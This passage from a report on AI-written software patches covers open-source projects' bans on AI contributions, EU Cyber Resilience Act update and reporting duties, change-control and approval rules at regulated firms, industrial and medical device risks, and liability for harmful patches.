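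Some projects go further and restrict or ban AI contributions. The Godot game engine bans autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code, and requires a person to approve every merge. The COSMIC desktop refuses any AI-generated content in pull requests. Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* reports that COSMIC's developers were spending too much time on unplanned submissions that they rarely accepted. Zig's *Code of Conduct* also forbids using language models to find bugs, so reporting an AI-discovered vulnerability through the project's own channels breaks the rules even if the report is correct.

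Some projects reject AI-written patches, however good, because they object to the origin of the code. Under *Code provenance*, the contribution rules for the widely used machine emulator QEMU, maintainers decline any contribution that they know or suspect contains AI output. The reason is copyright. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the maintainers don't see how anyone can do that for a model's output. The rules do allow people to use AI for debugging and analysis, so someone could find a flaw with an agent and write the fix by hand.

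QEMU may relax its ban on AI-written contributions. Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed allowing AI-written bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests, along with some other low-risk changes. He argued that such fixes are easy to remove if a copyright problem arises, and that the limit would keep review manageable. Larger contributions would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. Another developer, Peter Maydell, objected to letting a maintainer accept that risk, since copyright trouble would affect the whole project. The ban was still in the published rules in August 2026.

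An operator that can't get a fix accepted can still apply it to its own copy of the software. Bun, which is written in Zig, keeps its own version of the Zig compiler. Willison (2026) reports that Bun made compiling four times faster in its version but doesn't plan to offer the change to Zig because Zig bans AI-written contributions. A Zig developer replied that the project would have refused the patch for technical reasons too. Anyone who keeps a separate version must merge every later release into it, which may take more work than the original fix.

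Aniszczyk and colleagues, writing for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), advise people who submit AI-assisted reports and patches to follow the project's own reporting rules and explain how they used AI. In a separate post, CNCF asks that a person review the finding, the proof of concept (PoC) and the proposed fix before filing, and tells submitters not to automate reports or comments. CNCF also warns about a common kind of worthless PoC, in which the model copies some of the project's code and attacks the copy. Such a PoC runs successfully but doesn't show that anyone could attack the real program.

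CNCF's post also recommends that whoever owns the code be responsible for the fix. Maintainers may prefer to direct a model themselves because they know the code better, so a submitter shouldn't expect the final patch to look like the suggested one.

### Products sold in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which include most connected devices and the software sold with or for them. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the Act exempts medical devices, motor vehicles and open-source software that nobody makes money from. It also explains that software customers only use through a browser isn't a product under the Act. The Act would therefore not cover the printing company's website, but it would cover a phone app the company sold and any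 server functions the app depends on.

Manufacturers must make it possible to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. These include, "where applicable", automatic updates that are turned on by default, according to Danish Standards' *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, which reproduces the Act's wording. Users must have an easy way to opt out and be able to postpone an update. The instructions must also explain how to turn automatic installation off, according to the copy of the Act on Springlex (2024).

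The words "where applicable" matter to industrial users. Under the Act's introductory recitals, the requirement for automatic updates isn't meant for products whose users wouldn't expect them, particularly in industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations.

Only some of the duties apply so far:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning of it, with fuller details within 72 hours | 11 September 2026 |
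| Send a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | 11 September 2026 |
| Provide security updates, automatic by default where applicable | 11 December 2027 |

The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the reporting dates and deadlines. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026), the other duties will cover products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them.

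None of these reporting deadlines applies to writing a patch. The 14 days start when a fix becomes available, so the reporting rules don't force a manufacturer to skip review. The Act will separately require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and to test and review their products' security regularly. It has no rule on whether a person or a model writes a patch, or whether a person must read it before release.

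"Automatic" in the Act therefore refers to installing the manufacturer's updates on the user's device. A manufacturer could comply whether engineers review every patch or no one does. But once most customers install updates by default, a faulty one reaches them quickly, as CrowdStrike's did, so manufacturers have good reason to be more careful before release.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require a manufacturer that fixes a flaw in an open-source component to share the fix with the component's maintainers. If an agent wrote the fix, some maintainers, such as QEMU's, may refuse it. The manufacturer will still have met its duty to share, but it will have to maintain its own version of the component. Aniszczyk and colleagues expect the Act's fines and short deadlines to produce more of these private versions, and warn that users may not know which version has the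 security fixes.

### Regulated firms

Banks, payment companies and government agencies usually have to follow change control, a procedure for recording, testing and approving changes before they go live. It often includes separation of duties, meaning that the person who writes a change is not allowed to approve it. This makes it harder for a careless or dishonest employee to change a live system alone.

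| Rules | Approval of changes | Provision that helps with fast patching |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, for companies that handle payment cards | Authorised parties must approve and document each change; a manual code reviewer can't be the author | Automated tools may do the code review |
| The 2024 technical standards under DORA, for EU financial firms | Those who approve changes must be independent of those who develop and implement them | Firms may approve emergency changes, including patches, after making them |
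| NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5, for US federal systems | The agency reviews and approves controlled changes; an optional control requires two people | An optional control covers installing updates automatically |

All three allow for fast patching. The EU standard is especially useful in an emergency because it lets a firm apply a patch first and approve it afterwards, provided that the firm has a procedure for this and documents the change. This matches the after-the-fact review in the earlier cost comparison.

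No official body seems to have answered whether a second AI agent can count as the approver. A second agent almost certainly cannot satisfy the optional two-person control in the NIST catalogue, because it calls for two qualified individuals who are accountable for the change. The payment-card standard is less clear. An AI tool can do the code review, but the standard separately requires approval by "authorized parties" and doesn't address whether software could be one.

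Using a second agent as the approver may also defeat the purpose of the rule. An administrator who controls both agents' instructions and accounts can still push a change through alone. The two agents may also make the same mistake, as many of Team Atlanta's did on the Wireshark flaw. A second agent is a useful check on the first, but a firm that records it as an independent approver risks having its auditors object.

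A firm can probably automate more safely if an authorised person approves a narrow class of changes in advance. Many firms already handle routine changes this way, such as installing a supplier's monthly updates. An auditor may or may not accept the same arrangement for code that an agent wrote, so the firm should ask before it turns on automatic patching.

In Kang's scheme for regulated firms, the agent that writes code can't approve that code's deployment. For the most sensitive group of changes, a person approves the agent's plan before it writes anything and then approves the deployment. For other code that directly affects customers, the agent works alone until a person approves the deployment. Only internal changes go live without approval. If it's unclear which group a change belongs to, the system uses the strictest one.

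Kang bases the strictest group on a 2025 Bank of Thailand policy that requires human participation or oversight when AI is used for functions such as approving loans, opening accounts and approving transfers. As Kang describes it, the policy covers AI that takes part in those decisions. Extending it to an agent that repairs the software behind them is Kang's interpretation, not a regulator's ruling. The precaution is sensible, since a wrong patch to the loan software could change thousands of decisions.

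### Industrial control and medical devices

Restarting an office computer to install a patch wastes a few minutes, but a factory computer may be controlling a valve, a robot arm or the pressure in a tank, and the machinery keeps moving while the computer restarts. An infusion pump that restarts may stop delivering a drug to a patient. A patch may also change a program's timing, which can be dangerous even if every calculation is still correct.

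Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, describes a controller that has run a packaging line for 15 years and restarts once a year, during a planned outage. Even scanning such equipment too aggressively can destabilise it. If a patch has to wait for the outage, an engineer can review it beforehand without leaving the controller vulnerable for longer. The operator therefore gains little by automating approval and should focus on protecting the controller until the outage, for example by restricting who can connect to it.

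Ghanem proposes an AI system for that kind of protection. It recommends changes to the defences around the machines, such as recording remote sessions, requiring a second login step or restricting connections between parts of the network, but it doesn't patch software. A gate with fixed rules, like the one described earlier, blocks any action that could affect safety.

The system would first learn in a simulated plant, because trial and error on a live one could hurt someone. It would then run in advisory mode, where operators accept or reject each recommendation and the system records their decisions. Ghanem includes this stage because it shows whether the system's picture of the plant is believable, whether operators understand its advice, and whether the advice fits the way they work. A simulation can't answer these questions, because the simulated plant may leave out what the operators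 know.

After that, the system could take a few passive and reversible actions without approval, such as recording more network traffic for a limited time. People would still approve anything that could interrupt production, unless they had authorised it in advance for a specific emergency. Patching a controller would be one of the last things to automate, because it changes the program that runs the machine and can be hard to reverse.

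Ghanem tested the system on 1,000 simulated attacks on a factory with 74 devices. Attackers reached the machinery 3.3% of the time, compared with 24.7% with fixed defences. The result supports adjusting defences during an attack, but the experiment didn't test whether starting in advisory mode prevents accidents. The reason to start that way is that a mistake does much more harm on a plant floor than in the simulation.

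Medical devices have similar physical risks but separate legal rules. US law requires makers of connected devices to supply security patches, and to do so as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. US quality rules require a maker to review, verify and approve a design change before implementing it, and to validate it where appropriate. A hospital's own agent shouldn't rewrite a pump's software, because the patient would then be connected to a device running software the maker hadn't tested. The hospital can isolate the pump on its network while it waits for the official patch, after checking that this doesn't cut off an alarm or a dosage record.

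### Responsibility for a harmful patch

People who write rules for AI systems agree that the model isn't responsible. Kang writes that a bank is responsible for the code it runs, whoever or whatever wrote it. Ghanem writes that "Responsibility cannot be delegated to a model". Open-source projects hold the person who submits a patch responsible for it. That person has to answer the maintainers' questions, but it remains unsettled who pays for any damage, because open-source licences usually disclaim liability.

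The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable if a defective update injures someone or destroys private data, and also if it fails to supply a security update that the product needed to stay safe. So a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by holding every patch back for review. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and businesses can't use it to claim for their own losses.

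Businesses mostly depend on their contracts, which often cap what a supplier has to pay. The main test so far is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the July 2024 crash, which was caused by a faulty update that did not involve AI. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed several claims to go ahead, including gross negligence. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer, and that Delta received the update even though it had turned automatic updates off. If courts accept arguments like these, a supplier that skips testing may lose some of its contract's protection, and a customer's choice to opt out of automatic updates may carry legal weight.

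No settled rule covers the harder case, in which one company's agent writes a bad patch and another company's gate applies it without anyone reading it. The operator chose to skip the review, but the vendor may have advertised the agent as safe to use that way, and the agent's model may come from a third company. A court might consider it careless to apply an unread patch to a payment system, but it might also consider it careless to leave a known flaw open for three weeks while a patch waited in a queue. Either way, the operator would have to explain its decision, and its best evidence would be the log, the replay results and the written promotion criteria.

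Ghanem recommends deciding in advance who is responsible and who is accountable for each kind of action the system can take. The printing company could put an engineer's name beside each entry on its list of permitted changes and let that engineer remove it. If nobody is willing to be named for a class of patches, the agent shouldn't apply those patches without approval.
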